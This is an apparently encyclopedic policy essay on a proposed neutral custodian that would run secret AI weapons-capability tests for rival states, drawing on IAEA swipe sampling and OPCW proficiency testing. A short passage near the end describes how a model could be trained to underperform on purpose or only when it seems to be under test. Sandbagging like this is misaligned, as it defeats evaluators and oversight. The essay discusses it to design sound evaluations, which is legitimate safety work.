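# Neutral third-party custodians for AI weapons-capability tests

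## Why rival states might need a neutral custodian

A neutral custodian for AI weapons-capability tests is a proposed body that would test AI models for states that do not trust each other. The custodian would write or receive the test questions, keep them secret, run them on a model and report the outcome. The submitting state (the one whose model, or whose company's model, is tested) would never see the questions, and the other side would never see the model. No such body appears to exist, although governments test models at home, allies sometimes test together, and engineers have shown that some of the necessary technology works.

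### What a weapons-capability test contains

These tests are meant to show whether a model would help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or mount a serious cyberattack. Testers usually want to measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to carry out the task compared with the tools that person already has. The direct way to measure it is a human uplift study, in which researchers give one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how far each gets. Because these studies are slow and expensive, testers more often put questions to the model, give it a task to carry out by itself, such as breaking into a mock computer network, or ask experts to coax harmful answers out of it.

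The basic unit of a test is the item, which is one question or task with its reference answer and a guide for grading partly correct answers. An item might describe a laboratory procedure that failed and ask why. The reference answer names the mistake, and the grading guide sets the credit for a diagnosis that comes close. All the items a tester holds make up the item pool, and each run of the test uses a sample from it. Each run produces transcripts, which are the complete record of what the tester asked and what the model wrote, including any steps the model took along the way.

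Testers also need skill at elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Elicitation techniques can also be used to improve models, so a state may want to keep them secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks and is now part of some reasoning models' standing prompts.

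### The model, the items and the results

Three things in such a test are secret, and they do not all belong to the same party.

A model's developer owns its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run a copy. The weights take an enormous investment to produce and may carry the abilities being tested. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which a company gave an outside tester an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights so that the tester could keep its questions private. If companies are this reluctant to share weights with friendly auditors at home, they are unlikely to share them with a foreign government.

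The test items belong to whoever wrote them, and the most familiar reason to keep them secret is that a model might otherwise see them before the test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare such a model to a student who peeked at the exam, whose perfect score means nothing. Test items can also leak by accident. Trask and colleagues cite earlier work that found strong signs of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Weapons tests also pose an information hazard, meaning that true information can do harm when it reaches the wrong reader. A well-made question about a weapon can teach something even without its answer, because it shows which step is hard and what an expert would worry about. Bucknall and colleagues add that a numerical test of a dangerous ability lets anyone trying to build a model with that ability measure their progress.

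A one-line test result may be safe to share, but the details usually are not. If the model succeeded, the transcript contains the harmful answer. Item-by-item scores would show a rival where the model is strong and, read alongside the test items, where the testers' own knowledge runs out. When Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, published *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that touch on national security, even though those companies cooperate with it.

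The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats the conflict between the owner's secrets and the tester's as a single problem, "mutual privacy", and argues that current methods protect the tester especially badly. The paper is about companies and their evaluators, but rival states face a similar problem. A company that breaks a non-disclosure agreement can be taken to court, whereas no court has that kind of authority over Washington and Beijing.

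### Why the simpler arrangements fall short

Allies can manage without a custodian. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. If rival states exchanged test items so that both could run the same test, each would be giving the other a list of the tasks it considers most dangerous, with answers. The recipient could train its models on the list, deliberately or carelessly, which would make later scores worthless. Even supporters of US-China cooperation stop short of such an exchange. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants the two governments to start by discussing how to test for extreme risks, but would have them withhold their prompting methods for extracting sensitive data and any specialist knowledge in dual-use fields such as biology. Those limits would let them discuss subjects such as how to organise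 a team of experts who attack a model, but not exchange test items.

A state could also open an account and question the rival's model through the public interface. This has the advantage of needing nobody's permission, but, as Trask and colleagues point out, the model's owner receives every question in plain text. Companies can promise not to log the questions, and the British institute asks for such guarantees, but the tester has to take the promise on trust. I doubt that either government would trust a company that answers to the other. The public version of a model also has safeguards, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge. Models that the developer has not yet released can't be tested this way.

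Each state could test its own models and report the results. This would keep secrets within its borders, and it is roughly what happens now. The weakness is selective reporting. Trask and colleagues describe a frontier laboratory that tried 27 private variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best scorer. In a weapons test, a state would be tempted to report a low score instead, which is easier to produce because the tester only has to prompt the model badly or stop early. Singer offers some encouraging evidence, noting that Shanghai AI Lab ran its own evaluations for extreme risks and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, called the results similar to what his company had found. But little depended on those results, and a state that stood to lose from an honest report would have more reason to distort it.

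Letting the rival's inspectors in would deal with dishonest reporting but create other problems. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware, security systems and vulnerabilities, and that joint testing may give visitors privileged access to models and testing systems, which they could then compromise. Remote evaluation also has risks. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) lists model theft and manipulation among them and counts nation-states among the serious threats. The inspectors would have concerns too, because they would be bringing their test items into a building where the host controls every machine.

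Each of these arrangements either exposes a secret to the party with the most reason to exploit it or relies on that party to report honestly on itself. A custodian would still have to be trusted, but it would have less reason to exploit the secrets. *Auditor in a box* proposes using a trusted computer instead of a custodian. Trask and colleagues have already run a double-blind evaluation, in which neither side sees the other's secret. They ran it inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that the machine's operator cannot read. This helps a great deal with running a test, but somebody still has to write the items, decide what counts as a dangerous score and vouch for the hardware, and two rivals are unlikely to leave those jobs to each other.

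### Open-weight models

All of this applies only weakly to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A tester can run them on its own machines, so the test items and results stay there. Trask and colleagues call this case "trivial".

The best open-weight models are Chinese, while the leading American companies keep their strongest models closed. An American agency can therefore download a leading Chinese model and run its most secret test items on it without telling anyone, but a Chinese agency cannot do the same with the strongest American models. A custodian matters mainly for closed models, which today are above all American, and for unreleased models on both sides. Unreleased models deserve more attention than they get, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. A test of an open model is therefore most useful before publication, when only its developer has it.

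The two sides would therefore not gain equally. Beijing would get information about American models that it now lacks, while Washington would get less because it can already examine much of what China produces. The benefits to the United States would be early testing of Chinese models, access to any that China keeps closed, and whatever value there is in Beijing not having to guess about American ones. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, the United States would have much more reason to want a custodian.

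### An early version of the idea

The idea of a go-between for AI tests goes back at least to the discussion of *Hashmarks* (Bricman, December 2023). *Hashmarks* proposed a way to publish tests on sensitive subjects without publishing the answers. The questions stay readable, but the test's author passes each answer through a cryptographic hash, a one-way scrambling function. Anyone can hash a model's answer the same way and check whether the two match, without reading the correct one. A reader could still search for the answer by hashing many guesses, so Bricman chose a deliberately slow function. By his estimate, a million guesses would take one core of a modern processor a couple of years.

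A commenter on the forum LessWrong, who was writing sensitive tests at the time, objected that the questions gave away too much. The commenter argued that mixing them with harmless ones would help only up to a point, since some would be unsafe among any plausible number of distractors. The commenter suggested using an organisation that both parties trust, like an escrow company. The test's author would send it the questions, and the developer would send it a copy of the model. It would run the test on a highly secure computing cluster, report the result, and then provably delete everything. The commenter was almost certainly Nathan Helm-Burger, whose name is on the next comment in the exchange, but the comment's exact date is less certain.

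Bricman liked the idea but pointed out in *All of Paul Bricman's Comments + Replies* that moving a huge model from its developer's custom-built systems to someone else's would be difficult, and that it would be attractive if the model could stay where it was. Helm-Burger answered that he had been imagining an international inspector who would set up the test inside the developer's own data centre and take responsibility for deleting the logs and test items afterwards. The original comment is about a test author and a company, and the idea begins to look like an arrangement between states only when the inspector is added.

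### Where the diplomacy stands

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. By Singer's account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation that the two governments would hold a dialogue. In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, they proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the proposal against a background of mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

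The Washington summit made the dialogue formal. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which agree on a dialogue about risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for incidents. The texts use different names for the technology, which the White House now calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

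On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, previewed the next meeting and said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Exchanging practices is a much smaller step than exchanging test items, and submitting models to a third party would be a larger step still. According to the same report, when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That reluctance makes him an unpromising sponsor of common international rules.

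Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, with their disputes over AI chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent afterwards stressed their agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two leaders are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed a neutral custodian.

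### The case that agreement is unrealistic

James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons have lost touch with reality. He thinks an agreement needs a shared sense of threat, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Soviet and American leaders, and a shared belief that the parties must act on it. He sees little sign of that belief in Russia or China. He also thinks an agreement needs few participants, which counts against the United Nations and against treating companies as the equals of states. Lewis suspects that China might join talks mainly to slow the United States down. He says that in conventional arms talks, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

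He thinks biology makes things worse because so much of the equipment has innocent uses. People working on earlier controls even considered restricting breweries. He adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change the reasons for not using them.

Some of this is already out of date. Lewis wrote on 31 August, and within four weeks the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account of the September talks, Xi told Trump the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. That is hard to reconcile with a flat refusal to engage, though such statements are easy to make and commit neither country to any limits.

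A better reply is that a custodian requires less than the agreement Lewis has in mind. It would report a finding, not cap anyone's models, and two states could set one up between themselves, which suits his preference for few participants. The brewery problem also does not fully apply, because a capability test measures what a model can do, while a brewery inspector has to judge what the owner means to do with the equipment.

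Lewis does not discuss another reason for wanting such findings. Nathan Paxton, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, argues that states tend to assume the worst of each other, so an American lead in AI could alter China's judgement of what the United States intends with biological weapons. On this account, misperception is itself a danger. A credible outside test might reduce it, though it is unclear by how much, since a test reveals little about intentions. The information would also flow both ways. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former officials recommend AI safety talks to Washington because they offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, which is also a reason for Beijing to be careful.

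Lewis's story about thresholds is the part of his argument that does apply to a custodian. Someone has to choose the test items, and that choice will determine whose models look dangerous. If, say, American models were stronger at cyberattack and Chinese models at chemistry, each government would have a motive to press for a pool weighted towards the other's strengths, and could defend every item in it on technical grounds.

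## How IAEA and OPCW laboratories test samples for states that distrust each other

Rival governments already rely on outside laboratories for findings about each other's nuclear and chemical activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material as they have declared, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Both send samples to national laboratories, including some that belong to the American, Russian and Chinese governments. These arrangements are the nearest working precedent for a custodian. Most of the procedure is meant to keep laboratories from favouring their own side or appearing to, but governments still sometimes reject results they dislike.

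### How the IAEA handles a swipe

The IAEA looks for undeclared nuclear work by wiping surfaces with cotton and analysing the residue. In the 1990s, its inspectors could not take ordinary samples from a bombed nuclear facility in Iraq, so they wiped equipment with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check* (last updated in 2017). Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, so the mixture on a towel is evidence of what people had been doing at the site.

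The method works because nuclear dust is so hard to remove. Stephan Vogt, who then ran the agency's Environmental Sample Laboratory, compared a nuclear facility to a kitchen, where a speck always remains however well you clean. His laboratory's instruments could detect uranium or plutonium weighing less than a trillionth of a gram. *Environmental Sampling Information*, by Kuhn and Fischer, explains that the agency began collecting swipes in 1996 at enrichment plants and at sites with hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling highly radioactive material. By the end of 1999 it had sampled 81 facilities to establish their normal traces, which analysts could then compare with later swipes.

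Each sampling kit comes from the laboratory's clean room, where filtered air keeps stray particles out. It holds two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton swipes and a supply of zip-lock bags. The inspector opens the sealed package only at the inspection site and wipes surfaces at several points. Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* reports that each cloth then goes into its own plastic bag, and all the bags go with the paperwork into a larger one, which the inspector delivers by hand or sends by secure transport. Double bagging keeps dust from one room off the swipe from another, which matters because a trillionth of a gram can change the finding. The kit also contains "pre-inspection check samples", presumably to show whether the inspectors brought any contamination with them.

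IAEA staff at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, screen the swipes for radioactivity and for their main elements, and replace the names of the country and the place with a code. The agency's two accounts give these steps in opposite orders, but in both, a swipe carries only its code by the time it leaves for a national laboratory.

The IAEA sends most of its environmental swipe samples to outside laboratories. Its own laboratory at Seibersdorf analyses nearly all the samples of nuclear material, which the agency uses to check states' accounts, but can handle no more than 20% of the environmental samples, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). The network that analyses the rest had 26 qualified laboratories in mid-2025, a figure that covers both kinds of sample. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and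 Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) places them in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and at the European Commission. Wagman counts 16 laboratories outside Seibersdorf that are qualified for environmental work.

The national laboratories measure, among other things, the proportions of uranium and plutonium isotopes on each swipe, and the results go into a secure database. The IAEA mixes the inspection swipes with blind controls, which are samples whose correct results it knows and the laboratories do not. Kuhn and Fischer describe a database that lets analysts compare measurements with known standards and track each laboratory's performance. The agency also runs regular exercises to compare laboratories.

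A technician in one of these laboratories who wanted to protect their own government would have to alter results blindly, because the code hides which swipes came from that country. Most of the alterations would affect other countries' samples, and a few would affect controls, where the IAEA would notice. The technician could still try to guess a swipe's origin, because coding cannot hide an unusual mixture that might point to one of a few plants in the world. But the guesses would have to be right repeatedly.

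Analysts at the agency then compare the measurements with what the state has declared. A State Evaluation Group, which includes inspectors and analysts, weighs their reports alongside everything else the agency knows about the state, and the findings appear in an annual report. No single laboratory decides whether a state has kept its promises. For most swipes, the people who do the measuring do not know which state the sample came from.

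In the best-known recent case, IAEA inspectors visited three undeclared sites in Iran, at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, in 2019 and 2020 under a procedure called complementary access. They found man-made uranium particles at all three, as the agency's Director General reminded its Board of Governors in 2025. Laboratory work could establish that somebody had processed uranium and that traces of it had reached these sites, but not how the traces got there or what the work was for. The agency put those questions to Iran, including at high-level meetings, and some five years later the matter was still open.

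The laboratory network also grows slowly. The number of environmental samples rose from roughly 300 to 600 a year over about a decade, while few laboratories joined. Balsley and colleagues, who all work at the IAEA, say that by 2024 the average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. Qualifying a new laboratory typically takes two to five years.

### How the OPCW examines its laboratories

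The OPCW also depends on national laboratories, and it has a more formal way than the IAEA of deciding which to trust. Any laboratory in a member state can apply to become a designated laboratory, and the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes a beginners' test and a twinning programme for those that are not ready. A laboratory can be designated for environmental samples such as soil, biomedical samples such as blood, or both. For either designation, it needs an accredited quality system and a series of good results in the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyse samples whose contents the organisers know.

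The 58th environmental test, the latest with results in the OPCW's designation list of March 2026, shows how an examination runs. Member states had until 26 September 2025 to nominate laboratories, and the OPCW (2025) warned entrants to arrange customs clearance for the samples in advance. A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples, with dispatch planned for 24 October. Participants in these tests receive two sets, for instance one of soil and one of an organic liquid. Atas, in slides on the tests, lists three things in each set:

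- a sample, which stands in for an authentic one and contains the chemicals to be found;
- a blank, which is similar material with nothing added;
- a control, to which the preparers have added control chemicals.

If a laboratory finds a suspicious chemical in the blank, its own equipment is probably contaminated. If it misses the chemicals in the control, its method is not sensitive enough, and a negative result on the real sample means little.

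Participants have 15 days from first opening the samples to reporting the result. A scientist named Sarah, from the British defence laboratory at Porton Down, described the weekends and long hours in Wired-GOV's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025). In the 58th test, the preparers had added seven chemicals, and 25 laboratories competed for a grade. The OPCW (2026) published the results by name:

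| Grade | What the laboratory identified, with sufficient data | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | All seven chemicals | 12 |
| B | Six of the seven | 8 |
| C | More chemicals than it missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

The table's phrase "with sufficient data" means that a laboratory gets credit for identifying a chemical only if it supplies enough evidence for others to check the result. Seven of the eight laboratories with a B reported all seven chemicals but did not supply good enough evidence for one of them. A Hungarian army laboratory also reported all seven but supplied adequate data for none, and received a D.

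Reporting a chemical that isn't there is worse still. In a biomedical test earlier in 2025, the OPCW (2025) gave an F to a Moroccan police laboratory that missed all four chemicals and reported two false ones. The same laboratory found all seven chemicals in the 58th environmental test, which it entered on a trial basis, without a grade. Strict grading makes sense because a false positive in a real case could amount to a false accusation of using chemical weapons.

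Laboratories can respond to the OPCW's evaluation of their results. After the 58th test, OPCW staff and participants discussed the preliminary evaluation at a meeting in February 2026, and each participant had two weeks to comment and say whether it accepted its grade. Any laboratory that made an error then had to report the cause and what it had done to fix the problem. The OPCW bars any laboratory that does not send this report from the next test.

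To keep its designation under the rules in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory must normally take a test every calendar year, and its three most recent grades must be at least two As and a B. Otherwise the OPCW may suspend the laboratory or withdraw its designation. In either case it can no longer receive authentic samples, though it may still do other work for the organisation.

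In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 24 countries. China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States had two each. The others were in Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Finland, France, Germany, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Pakistan, Poland, Romania, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Four of the 29 were suspended. The OPCW did not name them, but it published every laboratory's grades, and exactly four laboratories fall short of the rule: one of India's two, and those of Japan, Poland and Romania. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2024) listed 30 laboratories in August 2024, only one of them suspended.

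Japan's last three grades were C, C and B, so its laboratory needs an A in each of the next two tests to recover its standing, and participants are not due to discuss the results of the second until February 2027. The OPCW is evidently willing to sideline a wealthy member state's laboratory for a year or two. Meanwhile, both Russian laboratories, both Chinese ones and Iran's received only As in the six most recent tests.

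Laboratories from rival states also help run each other's tests. The OPCW asks for volunteers among the designated laboratories to prepare the samples and help evaluate the results. Its schedule for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025) assigns a British laboratory to prepare the 11th biomedical test and a Chinese military laboratory to help evaluate it. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is assigned to help evaluate the 60th environmental test, whose samples were due to go out in October 2026. Chinese military chemists have therefore helped evaluate Western laboratories, and Livermore may now be helping to evaluate theirs. Each participant has a code number, presumably so that the helpers don't know whose work they are evaluating. The OPCW remains in charge of the test and grades the helpers too.

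### Salisbury and the control sample

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer convicted of espionage, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Britain then asked the OPCW to check the identification.

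An OPCW team took its own samples. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) says the team took blood from the Skripals and a police officer who had fallen ill, after checking their identities against official photo documents. The team also collected material from sites of possible contamination and asked for portions of the samples the British had gathered earlier, to verify the British analysis. Peter Wilson, the British ambassador to the OPCW, later stressed that the team had used only its own equipment, which ruled out contamination from British tools (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson*, 2018).

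The sealed samples reached the OPCW's laboratory on 23 March. According to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), staff split each sample in front of a British expert and gave Britain a portion. They sent the environmental samples to two designated laboratories and the biomedical samples to two others, and did not tell member states which ones. On 12 April the OPCW announced that the results confirmed the British identification. It left the chemical's name out of the public summary but included it in a classified report for member states.

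Two days later Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, named Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland as one of the laboratories and said it had found traces of BZ and its precursors in the samples. BZ is a disorienting drug once meant for military use, and its precursors are the chemicals used to make it. Lavrov said that NATO countries had stocked BZ, while the Soviet Union and Russia had never developed it. PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent* reported his claim that Moscow had received the laboratory's findings from it confidentially.

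*Novichok between opinion and fact*, a commentary on the chemical weapons blog The Trench, translates Lavrov's speech and corrects it on two points. BZ is not a nerve agent, and the Soviet Union had its own variant, Substance 78. The translation shows that Lavrov acknowledged the Novichok finding but added BZ to the story, apparently to suggest that the poison could have come from the West.

Spiez could not defend itself or even confirm that it had taken part. Its spokesman, Andreas Bucher, told the Russian agency TASS on 16 April that the laboratory was contractually bound to confidentiality and could not comment (TASS's *Swiss Spiez Laboratory 'bound to OPCW for confidentiality', says spokesperson*).

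The OPCW answered on 18 April in a closing statement by its Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, which is included in its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He explained that the OPCW's own laboratory had put a BZ precursor known as 3Q in the control sample. Two designated laboratories had found and reported it, as they were supposed to, and it had nothing to do with the material from Salisbury. Wilson said that all four laboratories had detected the nerve agent and that none had detected BZ in any sample from the city. Wilson spoke for one of the parties to the dispute, but Üzümcü's account agrees with his.

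The following day, The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018) reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry remained sceptical. Better evidence came later in 2018, after Charles Rowley and Dawn Sturgess were also poisoned. A second OPCW mission collected new samples, and the OPCW (2018) reported that designated laboratories had found the same nerve agent, at a concentration of 97 to 98% in one sample. A mistake in the Salisbury analysis is unlikely to have been repeated in the second one.

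By the OPCW's account, the laboratories did nothing wrong and the control worked as intended. The dispute began when somebody quoted a finding without saying which sample it came from. Lavrov's information evidently had some basis, since the 3Q result existed. He may have learned of it without a leak, because Üzümcü said that the classified report, which every member state could read, reflected the finding. The OPCW withholds the laboratories' own full reports from member states to protect the laboratories' identities, so the outside world had to take its word for what the control had contained.

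That explanation was accurate, but it came four days after the accusation, when it could look like an excuse. A custodian could easily do better by giving both states a sealed description of its controls before each run, to be opened if anyone disputed the result. This would not stop a foreign minister from making a misleading speech, but it would let everyone else quickly check the custodian's reply.

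Wilson conceded that neither the British analysis nor the OPCW's identified the country or laboratory that had made the poison. Britain based its case against Russia on other grounds, including intelligence and motive. A custodian's findings would be similarly limited, since a capability test reveals little about intentions.

### What a custodian could copy

The OPCW's recurring examination would transfer most easily to AI testing. A custodian's testers need to be good at elicitation, and the only way to find out whether they are is to give them a model the examiners already understand and see how much of its ability they bring out. Open-weight models would suit this because both states can run them and check the expected result. The OPCW's rolling rule would also work for AI testers, as would its practice of letting rivals prepare and mark the examinations. An American team could set one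 examination and a Chinese team could help mark it, and they could swap roles for the next.

Proficiency tests are harder to mark for AI evaluation teams because nobody knows a model's full ability in the way that chemists know what they put in a soil sample. The reference figure is only the best result anyone has got from the model so far. A team that beat it might be better than the examiners, but a marking scheme modelled too closely on the OPCW's would count the team's extra findings as false positives. The examiners could create something closer to a spiked soil sample by training a model on harmless made-up facts and checking whether the team could find them, though this would be a weaker test of how well the team handles real skills.

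The IAEA takes two to five years to qualify a laboratory. A custodian that took that long to qualify a team would be qualifying people on models that had long been replaced. But a test on the OPCW's 15-day timescale could fit between the end of a model's training and its release, provided that the custodian already had its teams in place.

Using several teams would also suit AI tests, although disagreement between them means something different. If two laboratories disagree about whether a chemical is in a soil sample, at least one of them is wrong, but two teams can honestly get different scores from the same model because one prompts it better. The higher score usually deserves more weight, since poor prompting can hide an ability but cannot create one, unless the team supplied part of the answer itself, which a reader of the transcripts should be able to spot. A custodian would therefore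 want several teams mainly to find abilities that one of them had missed, and averaging their scores would lose that advantage.

Using a second team also has a bigger drawback in AI testing than in chemistry. The OPCW gives up only a few grams of soil when it sends part of a sample to another laboratory, but a custodian that brings in another team lets more people read the test items. The custodian might limit this by giving each team a different part of the item pool, with a small overlap for comparison, but then a low score could mean either a weak team or a hard set of questions.

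Blind controls are as useful for testing models as for testing swipes. The custodian would give the tester some models whose correct results it already knew, and the tester would not be able to tell which ones they were. The Salisbury case shows why the record of the controls should be kept as carefully as the results.

Anonymity is the weakest of the features that carry over. The IAEA can hide one country's swipe among about 600 a year. A custodian working for two governments might receive only a handful of models, and a code number hides very little when there are only two possible owners. An experienced tester can also recognise a model by its wording, layout and refusals, and some models will output their maker's name if asked. A custodian could reduce the problem by showing graders only short final answers, or by mixing in answers from other models. That works for a question with a one-line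 answer but poorly for a long task in which the model plans and explains its steps. The person running such a task will often know whose model it is, so the custodian would have to protect the result another way, such as by having somebody from each side grade the same transcript.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Inspectors collect their own samples. In Salisbury, OPCW staff began the chain of custody with their own equipment and a check of the patients' identity documents. An AI custodian would have to test whatever the submitting state gave it, or gave it access to. A developer could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, with no outward sign of the substitution. The closest equivalent to checking a patient's identity would be proving that the model under test is the one the developer runs.

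The IAEA's swipe sampling works because enrichment leaves traces that people can't fully remove, however hard they scrub. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a copy of its model to fail at biology, submit that copy and keep the original. It might also train the model to do badly only when it seems to be under test. A clean swipe is therefore stronger evidence of innocence than a low score would be, unless the custodian can rule out this sort of tampering.

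A sample also does not change when people learn about it. The OPCW listed all seven chemicals from the 58th test in its public results, which was safe because knowing last year's list does not help a chemist find this year's chemicals. The IAEA and the OPCW can be open about their methods while hiding whose sample it is and who analysed it. A custodian would have to hide the test items themselves, possibly for years, because an item loses its value once the developer has seen it.

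Britain kept a portion of every Salisbury sample and could have repeated the analysis if it had doubted the result. Every member state received the classified report, and the OPCW marks its laboratories down when they do not show their evidence. The equivalent evidence in an AI weapons test is the transcript, which a custodian could not safely give to both governments to answer criticism. A submitting state that received a bad result would have to accept it with much less evidence to examine than Britain or Russia had.

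A laboratory uses up its sample, and a portion kept in reserve may degrade. A model can be copied perfectly, and a stored copy would behave years later just as it did on the day of the test, so a custodian that kept one could settle a dispute by running the test again. However, a model's weights, unlike a swipe, are well worth stealing, so a state's willingness to leave a copy might depend on how much it trusted the custodian's security, and governments are unlikely to start with that trust. If the custodian deleted the model after the test, as the early proposal on LessWrong suggested, a state that challenged the result would have to submit the model again, and the custodian would have to establish again that it was the same one.

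## Choosing the body, its host country and its staff

Whether a government would leave a model with a custodian depends on who controls the custodian, where it is and whom it employs. The custodian could be a unit inside the IAEA or the OPCW, a new agency with its own treaty, a joint agency of two rival governments, or an existing institute that takes on the work, but each option would give some government a reason to refuse.

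### A unit inside the IAEA or the OPCW

Both organisations already have assets that a new body would take years to acquire, including legal immunity, rules for handling classified papers and a network of laboratories that rival governments put up with. But their mandates are too narrow, since neither has authority over viruses or cyberattacks. Their members would have to agree to widen those mandates, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention a single negative vote can defeat an amendment.

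Russia would be the most likely to cast that vote. On 24 November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, the committee of member states that supervises the OPCW. It got 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (*Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*, 2026). Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that countries with common military and political interests now hold more than a third of the seats, according to Теляшев in the Russian state outlet Vesti (*Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*, 2026). Russia lost a fair vote, but a government that sees the Council as a hostile bloc is unlikely to submit models to a unit under it.

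Washington would worry more about who could read the unit's findings. All of the OPCW's more than 190 members, including Russia and Iran, could read its classified report on Salisbury. American and Chinese companies would fear that findings about their unreleased models might be shared as widely. The unit could limit its reports to the two states concerned, but the other members would then be paying for findings they could not see.

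The IAEA has the same problem of numbers, and it is short of cash. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), complains that €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025, was still unpaid. Disputes over the agency's staff would also affect a new unit there. On the day of the OPCW vote, UNN ran a headline about Ukraine's demand that the IAEA cancel the appointment of a Russian official who is under sanctions.

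### A new agency with its own treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It puts an Executive Council at the top, with the United States and China as its first members and room for others later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance. The Council is kept small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to consent. Most of the plan goes far beyond testing, to a ban on training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. A custodian for weapons-capability tests could adopt the small council without the ban.

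The United States would be the main objector to a treaty, which would need a willing president and the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Trump is reluctant to add guardrails. China has been keener on global institutions and in 2025 proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai, but the United States would not store its test items there. Treaties are also slow, even among willing governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. An AI custodian that took as long would open several generations of models too late.

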